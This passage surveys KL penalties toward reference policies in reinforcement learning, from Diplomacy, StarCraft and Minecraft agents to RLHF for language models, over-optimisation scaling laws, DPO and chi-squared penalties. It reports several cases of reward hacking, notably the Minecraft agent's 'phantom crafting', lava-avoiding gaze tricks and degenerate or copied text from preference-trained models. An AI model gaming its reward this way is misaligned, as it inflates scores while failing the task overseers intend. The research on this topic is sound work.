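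Jacob and colleagues found that search can even make a clone more human-like. In chess and Go, they used the kind of search used in AlphaGo, whose preference for likely moves acts approximately as a forward KL penalty. Search raised a clone's accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. People look ahead before they move, and a clone without search may fail to capture this.

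### Diplodocus against human players

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended piKL to reinforcement learning. They trained their agent, Diplodocus, by self-play, while a fixed policy trained to imitate human players anchored its search on every turn. The value network therefore learned what positions are worth when the other players are strong but still play recognisably like humans.

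Some people play more conventionally than others, so a single β cannot describe everyone. Diplodocus draws a β for each player from several values and simulates the game many times. For its own move, it uses a low β of 0.0001, except on the first turn, when 0.01 gives it more varied and human-like openings. At 0.0001, an advantage of one percentage point in expected score multiplies an action's odds by e¹⁰⁰. The clone's preferences then have almost no direct influence on the agent's choice among the candidate actions, but they still affect what it expects the others to do.

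The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game included one of four programs and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Each program played 50 games. The table also gives the programs' scores in a separate test against other programs. The ranks come from Elo ratings of the 43 players, counting both people and programs, that played at least five tournament games.

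| Agent | Role of human data in training | Score against programs | Score against people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchored search, β of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchored search, β of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Learned to beat six clones | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The scores against people have standard errors of three or four percentage points. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, these errors are too large to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even BRBot. The test against programs separates the agents more clearly, with standard errors of one point. However, five of the eight baseline programs used the same kind of anchored search as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it. DORA's poor result is easier to interpret because DORA came well behind the other three agents in both tests.

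That test also included two agents that began with human weights but had no KL penalty. One scored 15%, barely more than DORA. The other, which again used the original clone to suggest moves during training, scored 20%. As in the AlphaStar experiment, human starting weights alone helped much less than an anchor kept throughout training. Agents without a lasting anchor moved steadily away from human play, while Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves well as its score rose.

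Three expert players reviewed anonymised games. Each named a Diplodocus agent as both the strongest and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another found it very weak. They largely agreed that DORA attacked too many neighbours at once, and one noted that it did not seem to allow for people's desire for revenge.

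### When human play is part of the task

Jacob and colleagues call staying near the human policy "desirable in and of itself" if the goal is a strong, human-like agent. That is clearly true of a program meant to imitate people or to be a natural training partner. Diplodocus had a slightly different purpose, which was to score well in games with people. Self-play measures the agent's score in games with copies of itself. The clone adds information that this reward lacks about how human players are likely to behave.

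BRBot's results support this interpretation. It was not penalised for departing from human play, yet it did much better against people than DORA because it had learned in games with six clones. An agent that cooperates with people therefore needs a good model of them more than it needs to copy them, though its play may still become more human because its partners will respond best to signals they recognise. The clone is an imperfect model, however. One expert thought BRBot succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes, which fits Bakhtin and colleagues' concern that such an agent learns to rely on the clone's blunders.

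In StarCraft, the players have directly opposed interests, and a win counts the same whatever style produced it. A perfect strategy for such a game would at least break even on average against any opponent. Human data should then matter only for finding good play, and an anchor that remains at the end of training can only make the best policy worse. Consistent with this, Jacob and colleagues guarantee that piKL reaches an equilibrium in such two-player games only to within an error that grows with β.

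DORA's two results are the best evidence for this distinction. With the same method and nearly the same rules, it beat top players in the two-player game without any human data, but did poorly among human-like agents in the seven-player game. Its difficulty in the larger game was therefore not simply a failure to explore. AlphaStar's agent without human data failed more completely, never learning to play StarCraft competently. It was rated below a very easy scripted bot that faced the same opponents, so unfamiliarity with human habits can hardly explain its weakness. Bakhtin and colleagues likewise note that AlphaStar used its KL penalty to help exploration, whereas theirs was meant to model people and coordinate with them.

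The distinction is less clear for agents that play imperfectly. Although the two-player DORA could beat top humans, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit it, and that opponent won 90.5% of the time. An agent with such weaknesses benefits from knowing which strategies people are likely to try. Vinyals and colleagues gave robustness against likely human play as a second reason for using human data.

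The game interface let AlphaStar select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and aim more precisely outside the camera view. AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these abilities, and Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the human data. The reward for winning gave it no reason to avoid using them, but DeepMind wanted a fair match with people, so even in StarCraft the human games may have conveyed something that the task reward left out.

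## Keeping pretrained skills during Minecraft training

AlphaStar learned from replays that recorded every command a player gave. Most recordings of people are ordinary video, which shows the screen but not the keys pressed. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, cloned behaviour from such video and then improved the clone with reinforcement learning.

The experiments used Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials from a world made of blocks and turn them into tools. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. The player must first turn wood into planks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, then use that pickaxe to mine stone for a stone pickaxe. Next, the player must mine iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and find three diamonds deep underground. Proficient players usually need more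 than 20 minutes.

The agent used a keyboard and mouse, as people do, and chose an action 20 times a second. Chopping a log takes 60 consecutive actions with the attack button held down. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. At this speed, even a learned skill is easily lost. If the agent holds the button with probability 0.99 at each step, it gets the log in 55% of attempts, but at 0.95 it gets the log in only 5%.

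### Cloning from unlabelled video

Baker and colleagues first hired people to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They then trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. This network infers the player's action at each moment from the video before and after it. Inferring an action this way is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. For example, if the inventory opens in the next frame, the player has just pressed the inventory key. The model got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings outside its training data.

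The researchers then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and kept the roughly 70,000 hours that showed the right game mode without logos or other clutter. The inverse dynamics model labelled these videos with actions, and a second network, which they called the foundation model, learned by behavioural cloning to predict the actions from past frames alone.

The foundation model could chop trees, swim and hunt animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. Baker and colleagues trained a copy further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first five minutes of new games. This "early-game model" made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but showed no new skills.

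### How a skill disappears before it pays

The foundation model had trained on videos of people smelting iron, so it may have had some ability to smelt, but it never got far enough by itself to try. Reinforcement learning can destroy such an ability before the agent earns any reward for using it. At first the agent earns rewards only for logs, planks and other simple items. Each update makes the actions that led to those rewards more likely, but it also changes weights that the network would use for smelting. If an update damages the ability to smelt, the agent's reward stays the same, because it isn't smelting yet. By the time it has ore and a furnace, it may have to rediscover the skill by chance.

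Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) attribute it to the agent getting worse at parts of a task that it handled well after pretraining but does not visit early in fine-tuning. Standard methods for retaining knowledge helped them raise the best neural network score in the dungeon game NetHack from 5,000 to over 10,000 points.

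To prevent forgetting, Baker and colleagues added an auxiliary loss,

L = ρ KL(π0‖π),

where π0 is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy and ρ is the weight. This is the forward KL, which suits the purpose. Suppose, to simplify, that using the furnace is a single choice that the pretrained policy makes 1% of the time, and that early training has cut this to one time in a million. The reverse KL is then about 0.01 nats and would rise no further if the skill vanished altogether. The forward KL is 0.08 nats and has no upper limit. In a network with a softmax output, the forward KL also pushes the score of the lost action back up about a thousand times as hard.

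Training usually computes the loss on the agent's own play, so the loss acts directly only in situations the agent reaches. It can preserve a rare habit, such as placing and opening a crafting table. If the agent doesn't reach smelting, the loss can protect that skill only indirectly, by limiting how much the shared weights change.

The KL loss also replaced the usual entropy bonus. Like the teacher in kickstarting, the pretrained policy is a more sensible default than random choice, especially in Minecraft, which requires long, precise sequences of actions.

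Baker and colleagues found that a high weight ρ kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one did not protect its skills. They therefore started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every training iteration, a slower version of the fading used in kickstarting. They say this guarantees that the agent can eventually maximise its reward, however far that takes it from the pretrained policy. But training lasted only about 4,000 iterations, which leaves ρ at about 0.027, or 14% of its initial value, so the finished agent was still weakly anchored to human play.

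### Four training runs

The main experiment compared four runs. Reinforcement learning used a smaller, 248-million-parameter version of the foundation model. The full runs took about 1.4 million ten-minute games.

| Starting policy | KL loss | Reward per game | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost none | Some sticks from breaking leaves, no reliable log collection |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelting |
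| Early-game model | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | No | Stalled after 100,000 games | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The last run, which had no KL loss, got better at collecting the four items that the early-game model could already obtain before reinforcement learning, but it didn't learn to obtain any others. With the KL loss, the same starting policy reached the goal. At the point in training where the unanchored run stalled, ρ in the anchored run would still have been about 0.17.

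The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of its ten-minute games, compared with 57% for human players who had the same goal and 20 minutes to reach it. The agent also found diamonds more often, in almost 20% of games compared with 15% for the humans, but it made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5%, compared with 12%. After finding diamonds, the agent made the pickaxe about one time in eight, while people usually did.

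A KL loss can only preserve skills that the pretrained policy already has. The foundation model, for example, failed to smelt, and Baker and colleagues think this was because its initial probability of smelting was too low, even when it had the right materials.

### What else changed without the KL loss

The two early-game runs differed in learning rate as well as in the KL loss. The run without the KL loss used a rate of 0.000003, about a seventh of the rate in the other runs. Baker and colleagues chose it because it worked best of the five rates they tried. At the standard rate, the unanchored agent did not even learn to collect logs. They suspect that the KL loss makes a higher rate usable by preventing large, harmful changes to the policy early in training, when the network that estimates future reward has barely begun to learn.

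If so, the KL loss helped both by preserving skills and by keeping fast learning stable, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. An anchored run at the lower learning rate would have shown how much of the gap was due to slower learning. The unanchored run also seems to have had no entropy bonus, since the KL loss had replaced it, so it may have had no incentive to keep exploring. Each result also comes from a single training run. Forgetting is still a plausible explanation, because a low learning rate is more likely to slow progress than to stop it completely. But the experiment is better evidence that the KL loss was useful than that it worked by preventing forgetting.

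### A reward for every item

Human play did not replace intermediate rewards in this experiment. The agent received a reward for every item on the way to the pickaxe, up to the quantity that a player might need:

- Wooden and stone items earned up to 1 for each type, so each of the first 20 planks was worth 1/20.
- Coal and torches earned up to 2 for each type.
- Iron ore, iron ingots and the iron pickaxe earned up to 4 for each type.
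- Each diamond earned 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8, without limit.

An agent that collected everything short of a diamond would earn a reward of 24. The best agent averaged 25, but it made the pickaxe in only 2.5% of games, so the pickaxe contributed about 0.2 of that average. Nearly all of its reward therefore came from intermediate steps. The agent needed the pretrained policy as well as these rewards, since the run that started from a random policy also had item rewards and learned almost nothing.

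These item rewards are not potential-based, because the agent keeps them after using up or losing the item. They can also mislead the agent. Baker and colleagues point out that the quickest way to get stone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but this leaves the crafting table behind, and the agent needs one to make a stone pickaxe.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems that shares an author with the VPT paper, reports a worse problem. The agent trained from the foundation model learned "phantom crafting", in which it clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and closed the inventory before the crafting grid filled. The item then appeared in the inventory and the agent received the reward, although it had crafted nothing and could not use the item. The anchor would have done little to discourage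 this, since players ordinarily browse recipes and close the inventory.

The agent trained from the early-game model did not adopt this exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers think this agent had a stronger tendency to craft properly, so it could reach the larger rewards that require real tools, which made the exploit a poor choice. A more focused reference policy may thus have prevented a reward exploit that a broader one allowed.

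The two accounts differ on how far the foundation-model run got. Dharna and colleagues write that it failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, which they attribute to phantom crafting. In the 2022 paper, the agent mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe, but failed at smelting. The two accounts may describe different runs.

More elaborate reward shaping gives the agent more ways to exploit the reward. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for Minecraft and revise them after reviewing the agent's failures. When one version rewarded movement, the agent went back and forth, much like the bicycle agent that rode in circles. A later version penalised having lava in view, so the agent looked up or down to keep it out of sight and stopped exploring properly. A third version restricted where the agent could look,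 and it learned to turn away from lava and carry on. The method obtained diamonds in 36.5% of attempts, but only after repeated corrections to the rewards.

### Diamonds by other means

Two later agents from Google DeepMind obtained diamonds but used human play quite differently. Both learn a world model, a network that predicts what happens after each action, and train their policy on the sequences it generates.

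*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which used no human data. All ten of its training runs found at least one diamond, while three other algorithms that also started from scratch found none. However, DreamerV3 had an easier interface than VPT. It saw a list of its inventory and could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials with a mouse. The researchers also made blocks easier to break, because a randomised policy struggles to hold a key down for long. DreamerV3 therefore does not show that human data was unnecessary for VPT, whose agent could hardly have chopped a log without it.

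*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which returned to keyboard and mouse controls and trained entirely on 2,541 hours of the recordings that OpenAI had released, with no practice in the game itself. The agent first learned to imitate the human players, then improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a KL loss to a frozen copy of the imitation policy at a weight of 0.3. Unlike Baker and colleagues, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used the reverse KL, to keep the agent within reasonable behaviour. This choice fits training without the real game, where the agent cannot discover that a strange action works only in the world model. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of obtaining iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and that of diamonds from zero to 0.7%.

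| Agent | Human data | Controls | Reward | Games with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 1,962 hours with actions, 70,000 without | Keyboard and mouse | For each item, more for later ones | Almost 20% in 10 minutes |
| DreamerV3 | None | Single crafting actions, easier block-breaking | 1 for each of 12 items, once per game | 0.4% in 30 minutes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with actions | Keyboard and mouse | For completing whichever of 20 tasks is set | 0.7% in 60 minutes |

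None of the three learned only from a reward for getting a diamond. DreamerV3 was also rewarded slightly for regaining health and penalised for losing it. Dreamer 4 had a separate reward for each task, such as mining iron ore or making a furnace, and in the test a fixed list of instructions determined which task it did next.

The success rates are not a fair ranking of the methods, because the amount of practice also differed greatly. According to the Dreamer 4 paper, VPT's reinforcement learning used 194,000 hours of play and DreamerV3 used 1,400.

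Language models have since progressed beyond collecting diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The team had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The agents received no reward for intermediate items and no human demonstrations for the task, and relied on what the model already knew about Minecraft. They recorded lessons in notes instead of retraining the network, so they did not risk overwriting its skills.

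The agents also had a much easier interface than VPT did. They wrote programs that could order a character to walk somewhere or craft an item, and they received exact descriptions of nearby blocks, even those hidden behind rock. The result comes from a single run on the Easy setting. Faldor and colleagues note that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. *EviCraft* (2026), a benchmark for Minecraft agents, still includes the diamond and the diamond pickaxe among its milestones.

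## KL penalties in language models trained on human preferences

Nobody knows how to write down a reward for a helpful answer the way one can for wins or diamonds in a game. Developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, much as Ibarz and colleagues used comparisons of Atari clips. The reward model is most reliable on text similar to the answers people compared. A language model trained to raise the reward model's score can drift towards other text, where the score may be far too high. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

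The KL penalty therefore mainly keeps the language model close to text that the reward model can score reliably, whereas in StarCraft II and Minecraft it mainly helped agents find rewards they would otherwise have missed. Exploration is less of a problem for a pretrained language model because it already writes fluent text and every answer receives a score.

### From melodies to InstructGPT

Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty in 2017 because they knew their music theory rules were an incomplete measure of a good melody. Earlier work on text had also started from a pretrained model, but reinforcement learning then overwrote what the model had learned. With the penalty, the share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63.3% to almost zero.

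Their experiment with molecules was less successful. Even after they added penalties for the exploits they had noticed, the model favoured simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Drug-likeness was part of the reward, but simple molecules did well on the other parts, and the average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, replaced handwritten rules with a learned reward. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters then maximised

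r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ),

where x is the passage, y the continuation, r the reward model's score and π0 the language model before reinforcement learning. With only 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's "positive and happy" continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model in the range where the reward model is valid. It also helps define the task, because people judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model wrote strings of cheerful words such as "easily easily easily".

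Training runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from π0. In some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target divergence, such as 10 nats for the sentiment task, and adjusted β during training. Each update raised β by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if the divergence was below.

An accident showed that a KL penalty can keep a model's writing fluent but does not correct a faulty reward. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, while training still kept the model close to natural language. People had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

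In the summarisation experiments, the trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, which worried Ziegler and colleagues. The researchers suspected that people were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The original model already copied some of the time, so the KL penalty was unlikely to prevent it. When reinforcement learning started from a model trained to imitate human summaries, copying fell to 6% and 30%, but the summaries were also less accurate. The starting policy therefore strongly affected how the model optimised the learned reward.

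OpenAI applied the approach to a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The procedure had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. This supervised model became both the starting point and the reference policy.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings by minimising −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the preferred answer and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the scores differ by 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.
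3. The supervised model practised on about 31,000 further prompts with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, to raise the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

The researchers added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Such models correctly predicted only 69.6% of choices by people whose choices were not in their training data. Some errors were unavoidable, because the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

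People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But reinforcement learning also lowered scores on public language benchmarks, so the KL penalty did not preserve every skill. To counter this, the researchers also trained the model to predict pretraining text during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT therefore had two anchors, a KL penalty towards the supervised model and a cloning loss on pretraining text.

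### A charge on every token

The reward model scores only the finished answer, but the program can calculate the penalty as the model writes. In the version described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), each token y_t brings a reward of

−β [ ln π(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln π0(y_t | x, y_<t) ],

where y_<t is the answer so far. The last token also brings the reward model's score for the whole answer.

Suppose an answer has three tokens. The learner gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the reference policy gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.3, and the finished answer scores 1. With β = 0.05, the first token has a penalty of 0.035 because the learner has doubled its probability. The second has no penalty because its probability is unchanged. The third also has a penalty of 0.035, but it receives the score, so its net reward is 0.965. The logarithms add up, so the total penalty is β ln(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)),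 as in the formula for whole answers.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a β of 0.05 with smaller reward models, but lowered it to 0.0325 with 70-billion-parameter reward models because training benefited from a lower value. This is consistent with the penalty compensating for errors in the reward model, since a better reward model should need a smaller penalty.

### Over-optimisation curves

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true measure of quality, the "gold" reward. They had this model choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They then trained a language model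 to maximise a proxy's score while tracking the gold reward.

They also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer chosen from 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The answer chosen from 100 was about a tornado, and its proxy score was higher, at 0.90, but its gold score was lower, at −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

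If d is the square root of KL(π‖π0), the gold reward under reinforcement learning was close to

R(d) = d (a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data, and the starting policy has a reward of 0. The curve rises to a peak at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. It returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. By then, all the improvement has gone. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was d(a − bd), with different constants. The researchers chose this form from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

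Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because its gold reward started higher, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model achieved a higher proxy score at any given divergence but no measurable improvement in gold reward. Runs with different coefficients followed the same gold curve, and those with larger coefficients stopped earlier along it, so the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as ending training early. The penalty can still be useful because developers can't see the gold curve in real training, but they have to guess the right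 coefficient β.

Gao and colleagues warned that their result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows its drift from the starting point even without a KL penalty. In 2022 the result was strong evidence that a KL penalty does not fix a faulty reward, but it came from one set-up. Later experiments have found cases in which the penalty does better than early stopping, and methods that achieve more true reward at the same divergence.

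### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it contains the same KL penalty. The best policy under the penalty satisfies r = β ln(π/π0) + β ln Z, so any policy is the best one for a reward of β ln(π/π0). Z depends only on the prompt and cancels when we compare two answers to it. The predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is then

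σ( β ln( π(y₁|x)/π0(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π(y₂|x)/π0(y₂|x) ) ),

and DPO adjusts π to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. At the start π equals π0, so every prediction is 50%. To predict a choice with 90% confidence, the model must raise the odds of the preferred answer over the other by a factor of about 81 at β = 0.5, but by 3.5 billion at β = 0.1. A smaller β thus lets the policy move further, as in ordinary training with a KL penalty.

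DPO also over-optimises in much the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse as training continued.

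The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in d did about equally well. The smallest model was the most prone to over-optimisation. IPO, a related method, was less prone to it than DPO. IPO trains the model towards a fixed margin between the two answers, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation without a reward model to an under-constrained training problem. The comparisons only determine how the model should rank the recorded answers, and many policies rank them correctly but behave differently on everything else. A tight KL penalty did not stop the model from relying on crude rules of thumb, and answer length explained more of the change in the model's probabilities when the KL budget was smaller.

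### Moving the reference policy

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that quality depends on the path of training, not only on the KL divergence from the starting policy. They tested reference resets, which replace the reference policy with a copy of the current learner at regular intervals. The task was again to summarise Reddit posts, with a large reward model as the gold standard.

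Resets raised the win rate against human summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They made almost no difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.0% compared with 82.5%).

Resets change the optimal policy in the same way as a weaker penalty. Each period of training multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so the optimal policy after i periods is proportional to π0 exp(ir/β). This is also the optimum for a fixed reference policy π0 with a coefficient of β/i. But no fixed coefficient that the researchers tried for Pythia 1B matched the results with resets, so the benefit must have come from the way training approached the optimum.

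Ackermann and colleagues explain this by the shape of the reward. They argue that true quality should not change abruptly between very similar answers, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error. After each reset, the policy gradient first grew, then shrank once the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the policy settled in a flatter region of the reward, and the reward model scored the policy's current answers more accurately.

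They then sought flat regions directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the training objective. This method, gradient regularisation, needs no reference policy. The next table shows results on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared Qwen 2.5 models' answers with reference answers.

| Training | Win rate, 0.5B | Win rate, 1.5B | Win rate, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
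| Supervised only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All these runs used early stopping, but those with a KL penalty still did clearly better than those without regularisation, so the penalty had a benefit that early stopping did not provide. The learning algorithm may explain why this differs from the 2022 result, since this version made only one update per batch and did not need PPO's limit on policy changes. Resets had no consistent advantage over a fixed reference policy on this task, so their large gains in summarisation may not carry over to other tasks.

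The theory also has gaps. It assumes continuous actions, while language models choose among discrete tokens. And if a proxy reward is wrong over a broad, flat region, gradient regularisation would not steer a model away from that region and could even favour it.

### Errors with heavy tails

Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, the expected true reward rises steadily with the proxy. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in true reward. Under these assumptions, more optimisation never lowers the expected true reward, so the fall in true reward that they observed must have another cause.

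One possible reason a KL penalty fails is that the reward error is occasionally very large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the base model. If the error is light-tailed, however, the optimal policy becomes arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens.

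A made-up example shows why. Suppose the error is independent of an answer's quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Under the reference policy, one answer in a trillion then has an error above 10,000. Consider a policy that writes such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference policy. It gains at least 100 in average proxy reward, but its answers are no better. Its KL divergence is only

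0.01 ln(0.01/10⁻¹²) + 0.99 ln 0.99 ≈ 0.22 nats.

A more extreme policy can have an even smaller divergence. If 0.1% of its answers have errors above a million, it gains at least 1,000 in average proxy reward with a divergence of about 0.03 nats. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero, whatever the coefficient β. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, an error above 10,000 would be so improbable that writing such answers 1% of the time would mean a divergence of about 500,000 nats.

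Kwa and colleagues searched for answers with extreme scores under existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, so heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimisation seen so far. Gao and colleagues instead suspect that the reward model extrapolates badly. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length beyond the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues worry more about future sources of reward, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in many real-world applications.

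### A chi-squared penalty

The example works because a KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of π/π0. Huang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), propose adding a penalty that grows much faster, based on the chi-squared divergence

χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(a) ( π(a)/π0(a) − 1 )².

For the policy that writes one-in-a-trillion answers 1% of the time, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, while the KL divergence is 0.22.

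If the reward model is trained on comparisons of answers from the reference policy, its average squared error on such answers is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learner's average error is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. The learner can therefore exploit larger errors only by increasing its χ² divergence from the reference policy, and the penalty on χ² eventually grows faster than the possible gain. KL divergence gives no such bound. In the heavy-tailed example, the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only about 1.7, but a policy with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from it has an average error above 100.

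This protection also makes the learner slower to adopt rare actions that are better. In the earlier three-action example, a chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 gives the best action a probability of 5% and an average reward of 0.45 overall. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 gives a similar average reward, 0.42, but the best action has a probability of 11%. Neither penalty can distinguish a rare action with a truly high reward from one whose reward the reward model overestimates.

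Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply the idea in χPO, a small change to DPO that adds π/π0 to ln(π/π0) in the loss. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares χPO with DPO, using its own implementation of χPO and a 1-billion-parameter model. χPO's summaries beat human ones 39.2% of the time, against 38.8% for DPO's. On film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment, χPO scored 92.8 and DPO 95.0. χPO's stronger guarantee brought no clear practical advantage in these two small tests.

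### Penalising where the policy goes

A penalty on actions can also stay small when the agent reaches very different situations. Suppose an agent first chooses one of two rooms and then spends 1,000 steps there. The reference policy chooses the second room 1% of the time. A learner that always chooses it has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at the first step, and can copy the reference policy from then on. The average divergence is less than 0.005 nats per step, yet the learner spends all its time in a room the reference policy rarely entered, where the proxy reward may be badly wrong.

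Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2025), therefore propose penalising the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. They treat a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in situations the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the reference policy's. If the correlation is c, and we measure each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

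true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − c²)χ²) ) / c.

This is because the proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, and the square-root term is the most the learner can gain from the remainder. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63. In the two-room example, χ² is about 99, and the true reward could fall by 3.7 despite the same proxy gain.

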